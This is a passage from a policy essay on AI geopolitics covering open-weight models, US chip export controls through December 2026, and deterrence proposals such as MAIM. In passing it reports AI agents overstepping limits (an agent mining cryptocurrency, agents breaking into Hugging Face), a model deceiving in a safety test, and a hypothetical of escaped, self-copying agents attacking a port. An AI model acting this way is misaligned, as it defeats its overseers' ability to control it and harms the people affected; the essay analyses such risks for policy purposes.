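Using a model costs little too. At the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. An isolated regime could afford to run many such attacks. Reading every citizen's messages or serving a whole economy would be much harder, because the number of copies a regime can run at once depends on how many chips it has.

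With so few chips, it also couldn't train the next generation. It could adapt a downloaded model to its own language or weapons and remove the refusals, but it would have to wait for Chinese or American developers to publish anything substantially better. France and the United Arab Emirates do train large models, but every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. Most of the world's governments can therefore run advanced AI but can't develop better models themselves, so their progress depends on what companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai decide to release for free.

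Middle powers may welcome being able to choose between American and Chinese models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises Britain not to follow if the United States restricts Chinese AI, because a ban would do the most harm to British firms that can't afford the largest American developers' fees. It also reports that in July President Xi Jinping promised countries in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia cooperation on AI through a new organisation based on China's own proposals. Such countries can get models from either side, so neither Washington nor Beijing could cut them off alone.

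A government that downloads a model also becomes responsible for supervising it. OpenAI had security teams and monitors available, and it still took weeks to notice what its agents were doing. A small state running K3 as an agent would have no help from Moonshot in spotting a similar failure, and a secretive state might not tell anyone if it found one.

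## What export controls restrict and what they leave free

Governments that want to limit a rival's AI have mostly tried to restrict the rival's supply of chips, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and resellers can get round a ban on foreign accounts. Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to other countries, and since 2022 the United States has used them to restrict which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. These controls are the most serious test so far of the argument's fourth step, that nothing a government tries will hold its rivals back.

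### Why chips are the point of control

Very few companies can make the best AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines needed to print their finest patterns. Nearly every step relies on some American design, software or tool, and the US government uses this reliance to claim authority over chips made abroad.

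Developers also need many chips. The weights of Kimi K3 fit on one hard drive, but the tens of thousands of chips that train a leading model fill a large building and use as much electricity as a town. Customs officers can count chips in a crate, and a chip that goes to one buyer can't also go to another. A smuggler can hide a few hundred chips fairly easily, but smuggling enough for a supercomputer is much harder.

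The idea of governing AI through chips came partly from people who worried about AI safety. Paul Triolo, whose Cairo Review essay opposes the controls, traces it to a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and others on the malicious use of AI. The early aim was to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI. Triolo thinks American officials went wrong when they turned the idea into a policy aimed almost entirely at China.

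### From October 2022 to the H200

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed the H800, a version of its H100 with connections between chips slow enough to stay within the limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS restricted the H800 too in late 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer.

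The most ambitious rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was never enforced. The Biden administration issued it in its last week to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The rule divided the world into tiers. Close allies could buy freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and most other countries would have been limited to roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027. Allies and the industry objected, and in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration said it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed on the books, however. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Congress's auditors accepted that the press release announcing a plan to rescind the rule had not rescinded it.

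President Trump then loosened the limits for China itself. After a summit with President Xi in 2025, he said he would allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January. BIS had previously refused applications to sell such chips to China by default, but it now decides each one individually if the exporter meets a list of conditions. A laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, sales to China must not delay American customers' orders, and the number of a given chip sold to China must not exceed half the number sold in the United States. The government also charges a 25 per cent tariff on the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, when they pass through the United States on their way to China.

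Few of the H200 chips that the US approved for sale to China had arrived by August. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, telling Congress in July that exports had so far been "minimal". By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by then, and the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips where they could. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

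In early November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. American export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law the chips had already reached the country Washington was worried about. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-type chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

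The size of the stockpile is uncertain. Kress put licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. If all 600,000 chips came from those sales, Nvidia sold them for an average of $4,000 each, a small fraction of their usual price. The anonymous sources may have the number wrong, or many of the chips may have reached Hong Kong through sales that Nvidia records under other countries.

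### The rules in December 2026

BIS issued its latest rule in mid-November, effective on the 19th. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop Chinese companies from getting round the limits by using chips remotely in other countries. In the announcement, BIS calls advanced AI chips "super intelligence" chips.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that already do this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks chips reach China through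 these countries. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt.

| Transaction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200 or similar chip, from the United States to a buyer in China | BIS decides case by case, with conditions |
| More powerful chip to a buyer in China | BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Advanced chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country | BIS presumes it will refuse |
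| Advanced chip to a foreign data centre that serves Chinese companies on a large scale | Exporter needs a licence |
| Weaker chip, below the limits | Exporter can sell it to China |
| Weights of an AI model | No specific control |

Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad have been a weak point in the controls. BIS first required licences for exports to them in November 2023, but the diffusion rule moved that requirement into a part of the regulations that the government later declined to enforce. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, says the requirement had applied all along. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that the confusion may have let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences for up to 18 months, and that Trump administration officials dispute that there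 was ever a gap.

Remote use was a larger gap in the controls. ServerNews' *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026), from a Russian technology site, links to a forecast that China will get computing power equal to 2.8 million H100s through foreign clouds by 2027. Some companies pulled back before the rule appeared. By early November, the site had reported that Oracle had given up a cloud contract with Tencent worth billions of dollars and that Nvidia had restricted cloud providers' dealings with China.

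The threshold for "significant" computing power still leaves a lot free. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, which is roughly the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 scores 15,832. A data centre can provide Chinese customers with up to 12 million of this performance in total, or about 760 H200s, before the rule applies. That is far too few to train a leading model, but if a copy of Kimi K3 needs 16 H200s, the data centre could run more than 40 copies for a customer in China without a licence.

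### Attempts to control the models themselves

The diffusion rule also contained the first American control on model weights. It would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Weights that a developer had published were exempt, because a licence can't restrict something anyone can download. The rule also wouldn't have affected a model that a Chinese company built in China. It would mainly have limited where American companies could store their weights. The rule of November 2026 formally deleted this control, which the government had never enforced.

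By then the Commerce Department had used a different power to make an American company withdraw two models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, whether in Beijing, London or Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order forced the company to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

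Researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared that attackers could use it to access the model's hacking capabilities. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that nearly all new releases would stop if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow failure. An unnamed official in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's response to the warning, saying it had damaged the government's trust.

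Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow without one. Commerce had used such letters before to restrict Nvidia's chips. As the legal basis for this one, it cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia and certain other countries.

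Neither power fits the order easily. The second concerns named countries, but the order applied to every foreigner in the world. A more basic problem is that answering a question over the internet may not export anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can legally count as an export to that person's country, but only if it "releases" the technology. A user of Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power.

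The government's best reply would probably be that foreigners could use the answers for distillation. According to the essay, this probably isn't enough, because the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a programmer can work out the source code from the program with a lot of effort. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, but no court had time to settle the matter.

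Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also had doubts. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the worrying ability was unique to these models or also present in open-weight models that remained on sale, and whether other departments had reviewed the decision. Kessler later told Congress that none had and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

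On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 and Fable 5 the next day.

The episode showed that Washington can cut off access to an American model within hours, as long as the weights are on the company's own servers. The power is clumsy, though. To keep two models from foreign spies, the government also took them away from American hospitals and software companies. Less than four weeks after Anthropic restored them, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, which the US government had no way to withdraw. The order also had little to do with operator control, since Mythos 5's deception in AISI's test came in July, after the government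 was satisfied.

### How much the controls have slowed China

Smuggling makes it hard to know how many chips China has. Writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, Grunewald and Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied on scattered evidence such as court cases and sellers' advertisements. In December 2025 the Justice Department described one network that had tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of chips through Megaspeed, a company in Singapore.

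Even the middle estimate was large compared with China's production at the time. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make no more than 200,000 that year. Officials who defend the controls have a reason to give a low figure, and Chinese output has grown since. By August 2026, James described Chinese chips as having cornered the home market, but they could lead in sales there and still be in short supply.

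Epoch AI's database of large AI computer clusters is a useful but incomplete guide to how much computing power the United States and China hold. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance in the database and China about 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. The real ratio may be smaller, because Chinese companies have good reason to hide their clusters and the figures leave out computing power those companies rent abroad.

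Chinese developers say that chips limit them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had always been the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2, released in December 2025, said the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. A month later Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of the team's chips, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount of computing power to research. These statements are better evidence than claims by American officials, because a company gains little by telling customers that its products are behind.

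Rising prices are another sign of a shortage. ServerNews, summarising a Reuters report, says that by late October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

It is much harder to say how much of the shortage the controls caused. Beijing caused some of it by reportedly approving purchases of fewer than 200,000 H200s, a third of the number said to be waiting in Hong Kong. Demand for AI has also grown quickly worldwide, and even American companies, which can legally buy as many chips as they can afford, complain of shortages. The tripling of the price therefore reflects both governments' restrictions and the growth in demand.

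Supporters of the controls point out that without the best equipment China produces fewer and worse chips, while critics say the controls drove it to build an industry that will eventually replace American suppliers. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, observe that China had already spent a decade investing heavily in independence from foreign chips, so it would have tried anyway. The controls probably made making its own chips harder and more urgent. They gave Chinese chip designers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but kept the best machines from the factories those designers depend on.

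The gap between the two countries' models, about seven months on average, doesn't settle whether the controls worked either. A gap that small could be taken as evidence that they failed, but Chinese engineers might have closed it altogether with more chips. Brundage, who helped to popularise the idea of governing AI through chips, and Werner think the controls have slowed China's catch-up but are only "postponing the inevitable". That seems the fairest reading of the evidence, though it leaves open how long the delay is.

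### More efficient training

A rough calculation can convert a shortage of chips into a delay. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that about every eight months, better methods halve the computing power needed to train a language model of a given ability. A rival with half as much computing power could then match today's leading model in eight months, even if it never got another chip. With a fifth as much, it would need about 19 months, and with a tenth as much, about 27. The researchers thought the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so a rival with a tenth as much computing power could need anywhere from 17 to 47 months.

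This calculation assumes that the rival learns the same methods as the leader and that the leader's model does not improve. In practice the leader keeps improving its model, so the rival matches an earlier version. The observed gap is also shorter than a five-to-one disadvantage would suggest. Chinese developers may have more computing power than the public figures show, and distillation and published research let them skip some of the leader's work. They may also concentrate their chips on fewer experiments.

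The chip shortage encourages developers to find better methods. Brundage and Werner give the example of DeepSeek, which got very good performance from a limited number of chips when it developed R1. They add that a tenfold increase in computing power improves a model by much less than ten times, so an American advantage in chips becomes a smaller advantage in ability. A fixed legal threshold also weakens each year as methods improve. If the eight-month estimate holds, within a year 760 H200s will be able to do as much training as more than 2,000 can today.

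Buyers can partly make up for weaker chips by ordering more of them. ServerNews reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker chip that the rules allow, for more than $35 billion. Weaker chips are poorly suited to training the largest models, because so many of them have to exchange data constantly, but they can run finished models for a great many users.

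### What a rival does with the chips it has

Chip export controls affect how much AI a rival can run and how soon it gets a new ability, but they have almost no effect on what it does with that AI. Suppose a country would have a million AI chips without controls and 100,000 with them, and its spies and armed forces use 20,000. Under controls, the government would supply those 20,000 first, leaving 80,000 for shops, schools and scientists instead of 980,000. In that case, controls meant to limit military use of AI would mainly reduce civilian use.

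This is less true of uses that need enormous computing power, such as mass surveillance or training a new leading model. If Katzke and Futerman are right that a decisive advantage would require extremely rapid AI research, that research would also need very large numbers of chips, and a shortage could matter a great deal. So the controls may work best against the largest and most distant military danger, and worst against hacking and other uses a rival can already manage with its existing chips.

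The controls also don't help a rival keep its AI under control, and they could make that harder. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race will become a race to the bottom on safety. Brundage and Werner warn that if China's leaders come to see American AI as a threat to their rule, they could respond by cutting corners on safety or, in the extreme, by going to war. Monitoring everything an AI agent does also requires chips, as does alignment research. A developer without enough chips to serve all its customers may be tempted to use fewer for this work, because it brings in no money.

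Export controls could also make accidents less likely or less severe. A rival that is very far behind may see no point in rushing, and a developer with few chips can run fewer agents, which limits how large an accident can become. Nobody has good evidence on whether the controls reduce the risk more than they increase it. A firewall caught Alibaba's ROME agent mining cryptocurrency, which shows that at least one Chinese company was monitoring how its processors were used, whether or not it was short of chips.

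### The case for the controls

Supporters argue that even a temporary lead is valuable because the leader can use it for safety work, as Aschenbrenner proposes, or to repair vulnerable software. They can accept everything Brundage and Werner say about postponement and reply that postponement is the purpose of export controls.

The other main argument for chip controls is that they limit the number of large AI projects, and so the number of places where control could fail and endanger everyone. They also concentrate advanced AI in fewer buildings, which makes it easier to supervise. This argument doesn't depend on China being hostile, since it would apply just as well to careless projects in friendly countries. The diffusion rule, whatever its faults, fit this argument better than the present rules do.

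Both arguments depend on the leader doing something useful with its lead. A reader in Beijing could fairly ask why concentrating computing power in the country whose agents broke into Hugging Face makes the world safer. By May 2025, China had restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals in response to American controls. If a lead is good because it allows caution, China could give the same reason for using its minerals to slow American developers.

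### The case against

Triolo makes the fullest case against the controls. Triolo estimates that they have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving them less to spend on research. The Chinese companies that build the strongest models are civilian, and Triolo sees no evidence that firms with military links would train or run sensitive systems in foreign data centres, since no government would send its secrets there. Triolo also blames the controls for holding up international work on AI safety.

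The complaint about safety work is fair, but the point about foreign data centres is weaker because models are easy to move. A civilian Chinese company could train a general model in Malaysia using only public data and carry the weights home on a hard drive. An army could then adapt the model on its own computers.

Triolo's most serious warning is that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI using chips that only Taiwan could make, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered. Cutting China off from those chips also removes one of its reasons for wanting the factories to keep running. Defenders of the controls can answer that Beijing's interest in Taiwan is much older than AI, and that a war would wreck China's economy too. That answer is reasonable in ordinary times but weaker if Chinese leaders think they are about to lose everything.

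Chinese officials have said for years that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hinder a competitor. The history of the rules gives them some support. The United States considered the H200 too dangerous to sell to China in 2024 but allowed its sale with a 25 per cent tariff in 2026, so it can hardly claim that security was its only concern. But China was not simply a customer unfairly deprived of chips, because when it could finally buy them in large numbers, it told its companies to hold back.

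Nvidia has argued against the controls longer and more loudly than any other company, and it stands to gain most from their removal. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. He argued that the United States would do better if China depended on American chips. Anthropic has an interest in keeping the controls, because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

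Events in 2026 weakened Huang's argument. When China was offered the H200, it chose to limit its dependence on American chips. Nvidia could reply that China had learned from four years of sudden bans not to rely on an American supplier, and that it might have chosen differently in 2021. That may well be true, but the distrust is hard to reverse, because Chinese officials know the next administration could change the rules again.

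Beijing's reluctance also probably makes the controls less useful in a negotiation. The writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests that Washington trade them for a joint policy on AI. That offer would have been most tempting when Chinese developers had no other source of good chips. Now that 600,000 H200s are apparently waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter China, American negotiators would probably have to offer newer chips or the machines that make them.

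## Whether threats could restrain a rival's AI programme

Export controls leave a rival free to do what it likes with the chips it already has. Threats might limit what it does with them, because they work on the people who decide how to use a weapon. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas, and neither used it against the other. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025), James Fearon cites research that attributes this to mutual deterrence. The argument's fourth step therefore needs a reason why threats would fail for AI when they have worked for other weapons that nobody could take away.

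### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think states could and should use threats to stop a rival from building a superintelligence on its own. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state would know this in advance, none would try. They think a rival's superintelligence endangers other states whether or not the rival controls it, so a government doesn't have to work out whether the rival is likely to keep control before it acts.

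The sabotage would escalate in steps, each giving the other side a chance to back down. It would start with covert interference that spoils a training run, and could progress to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

Under MAIM, states threaten to act before a rival finishes a dangerous AI system, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that the proposal is both a forecast that states will sabotage each other's projects anyway and advice that they agree on the ladder and the warnings first.

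### Seeing the project in time

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that a dangerous AI project would be as obvious as a nuclear missile launch, because a state might bury it or spread it over many sites. Even a rival that could watch the project might misjudge what the system could do.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis points out that developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that better tools can raise a model's abilities after its training ends. Foreign spies would have to work out from a distance what the engineers don't know. In 2026, OpenAI took about seven weeks to understand what its own agents were doing, which suggests he is right.

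Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect, and it would already need inspections to detect it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a leading project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to hide underground easily, and that security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax". They add that most forecasts put months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice. Their reply is weaker on what happens inside the data centres, because a satellite can find the buildings but can't show whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

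### Disabling it

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis thinks that smaller attacks would only cause delays. If someone corrupts a training run, the developer can go back to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If training methods improve as fast as Epoch AI thinks, a developer that lost 11 per cent of its chips would fall behind by about six weeks.

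Abecassis also draws on war games about superintelligence, in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both sides continued developing AI more slowly. He has not yet seen a game in which sabotage, or even missile strikes, halted AI development, though he says his sample is limited.

A delay could still be useful. One defender of MAIM, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, argues that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's. At the same rate of improvement, destroying half of the leader's chips would set it back about eight months. That would be enough to eliminate the average American lead over China, provided the leader didn't destroy the follower's chips in return. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months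 or years.

It is less clear that the prospect of a delay would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

Suppose, for illustration, that a project costs 1 and would be worth 10 if it succeeded. A government that weighs costs against benefits will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 90 per cent. If the project would be worth 100, that threshold rises to 99 per cent. The more valuable the project, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter it. But if the saboteurs would also do 10 units of damage elsewhere, say to ports and refineries, a 45 per cent chance is enough to deter the project worth 10. This is why Abecassis expects threats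 against AI projects to turn into threats of much wider punishment, which are more likely to start a war.

Abecassis concedes that real governments may be more cautious than this calculation assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful against a state that raced anyway, because having to spend heavily on protecting its data centres would slow its research, and its refusal to stop would reveal its intentions to everyone else.

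The proposal works only if data centres remain vulnerable. Delaney lists several ways to keep them so, including not adopting the highest level of cybersecurity, but terrorists and thieves could exploit the same weaknesses. Mazarr instead wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, and wants both countries to promise formally not to attack each other's AI progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of any attempt to slow the race. A government has to choose between keeping its data centres vulnerable and protecting them.

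### Agreeing on the line

Hendrycks's main example of a line that should trigger sabotage is fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, so a state could also approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. Laws often use loose words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. Delaney argues that although nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

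The jet example is less reassuring than it looks. A pilot near a foreign border knows that the flight is provocative and can easily turn back. AI companies use AI in their research every working day and may not know that they are approaching a vague line. They also have a strong reason not to stop, because using AI saves them time and money.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if all other communication fails, a state would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line. They also say that MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who attacked it. These two replies are hard to reconcile, because a government that can't tell who ruined its training run doesn't know whose line it crossed, and may not even be sure that the cause was sabotage rather than a software fault.

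Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which other states could see more easily. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which he later wrote with Scher and other colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances by agreement.

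### Keeping the conflict small

A state that sabotages a nuclear power's most valuable industry has to expect a response. Wildeford and Delaney note that an official American review of nuclear policy in 2018 raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and American officials who expect this might ignore a Chinese threat to sabotage American AI.

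Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other's research with near-paranoid intensity, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, and that talks and an agreed escalation ladder would reduce the danger. They are right that MAIM didn't create these dangers, but a government that adopts it has to prepare attacks on foreign data centres, which it could then launch on a false alarm.

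RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) suggests that war over AI is unlikely. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If so, the greater danger may come from a leader that is about to lose its lead, whereas MAIM mostly addresses states that fear being left behind.

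Whether threats work depends a lot on what leaders believe about AI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe exercises in which participants advised the American government on AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to an anxious rival. MAIM works only if leaders take superintelligence seriously, but taking it seriously also makes them more likely to attack by mistake.

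Beijing may not hold that belief. Mazarr writes that Chinese experts, by most reports, expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that China might be content to follow close behind, and might doubt that Washington could effectively control an AGI built by a private company.

Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He multiplies these to get about a 25 per cent chance of a delay of six months or more. By his own definitions, though, that delay requires only the first two steps, so its probability is 42 per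 cent, and 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they are high enough that the threat of attack should be taken seriously, though not relied on.

### Deterring an attack instead of a project

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague threats can work, pointing out that American generals have suggested they might respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, but this is weak evidence that the threat worked, since rivals may have had little reason to try in peacetime. It also concerns deterring an attack, which is much easier than deterring research.

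| | Deterring the building of a superintelligence | Deterring an attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| What the threatening state must find out | What a foreign developer's chips are doing | Who caused the blackout |
| What it must be able to do | Stop the project or delay it badly | Hurt the attacker in some way that matters to it |
| Where the line is | Somewhere in a gradual increase in automated research | At the attack |
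| What the rival gives up by complying | Possibly the most valuable technology it could own | One attack |

Threats can restrain a rival from using AI in large attacks. The threatening state doesn't need to know how good its rival's models are, or whether a person or an AI wrote any malicious code. Fearon argues that even a country with far better AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed state, because the victim could respond with nuclear weapons, perhaps only a few at first.

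Threats work less well against small or secret attacks. Mueller observes that an attacker who expects to stay hidden is hard to deter with threats of punishment, although an attack small enough to hide may achieve less. AI could make hiding easier. Wildeford and Delaney expect it to be able to imitate another country's coding style, and a spy agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no records with an American company. Threats cannot restrain some uses at all. A regime that uses AI to watch its own citizens knows that hardly any foreign government would risk a war to stop it.

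Threats of retaliation would also fail to deter attacks if a superintelligence could disarm every other state, because the victim could no longer retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to act while the system is still being built. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive, a state could tolerate a rival's superintelligence and rely on threats of retaliation, as long as the rival remained in control of it.

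### When a government no longer directs the system

A threat gives someone a reason to choose differently, but a government that has lost control of an AI system may be unable to comply even if it badly wants to. Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a state should punish "when an autonomous swarm with no clear operator attacks you".

Suppose AI agents that have escaped from an American company shut down the port of Shanghai, and Beijing threatens to retaliate unless the attack stops within a day. Washington orders the company to stop it, but the engineers can't because the agents are running on hijacked computers. Beijing can't easily tell whether Washington is unable to stop the attack or only pretending to be. Retaliating would punish people who were already trying to comply, and it wouldn't reopen the port.

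One exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series posed a similar problem. Participants played the president's senior security advisers after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and found that they needed to know who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response.

A government might try to threaten the AI itself. One of the seven conditions on Abecassis's checklist for deterrence is that the other party responds to what it could gain or lose. An uncontrolled AI might meet this condition, since a system with the goal of staying in operation would have something to lose. But the government would have to know the system's goals and convince it that the threat was real, and nobody knows how to do either.

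Force could still work where threats can't, because cutting the power to a data centre stops the system inside even if its owner has lost control of it. In that case, the host government might welcome the sabotage. Sabotage would be much less useful once the system had copied itself to computers in many countries, including the country that wanted to attack it.

Threats can do more before a government loses control of its AI. They might discourage it from starting a reckless project, and a rival could announce that it will hold the government responsible for whatever its AI does, whether or not anyone ordered it. This would give the government a good reason to spend money on containment. But if it were losing control, it would also have a reason to hide this, just when a warning would be most useful to other countries.

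## When holding back is in a state's own interest

A government might also slow its AI programme without any threat from abroad, because it thinks racing would be bad for its own country. Critics of a pause usually reply that it is too dangerous for any government to slow down while its rival continues. Whether they are right depends on how bad losing control would be compared with losing the race.

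### Two dilemmas

In a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the other side does, each side does better by racing, though both prefer joint restraint to both racing. The payoffs in this table are invented. The first number in each cell is the United States' payoff, and the second is China's.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| United States races | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

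The United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if China holds back, and 4 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so officials in both countries choose to race, and each country ends up with 4 when both could have had 6 by holding back. Promises to hold back don't help, because each country would gain by breaking its own.
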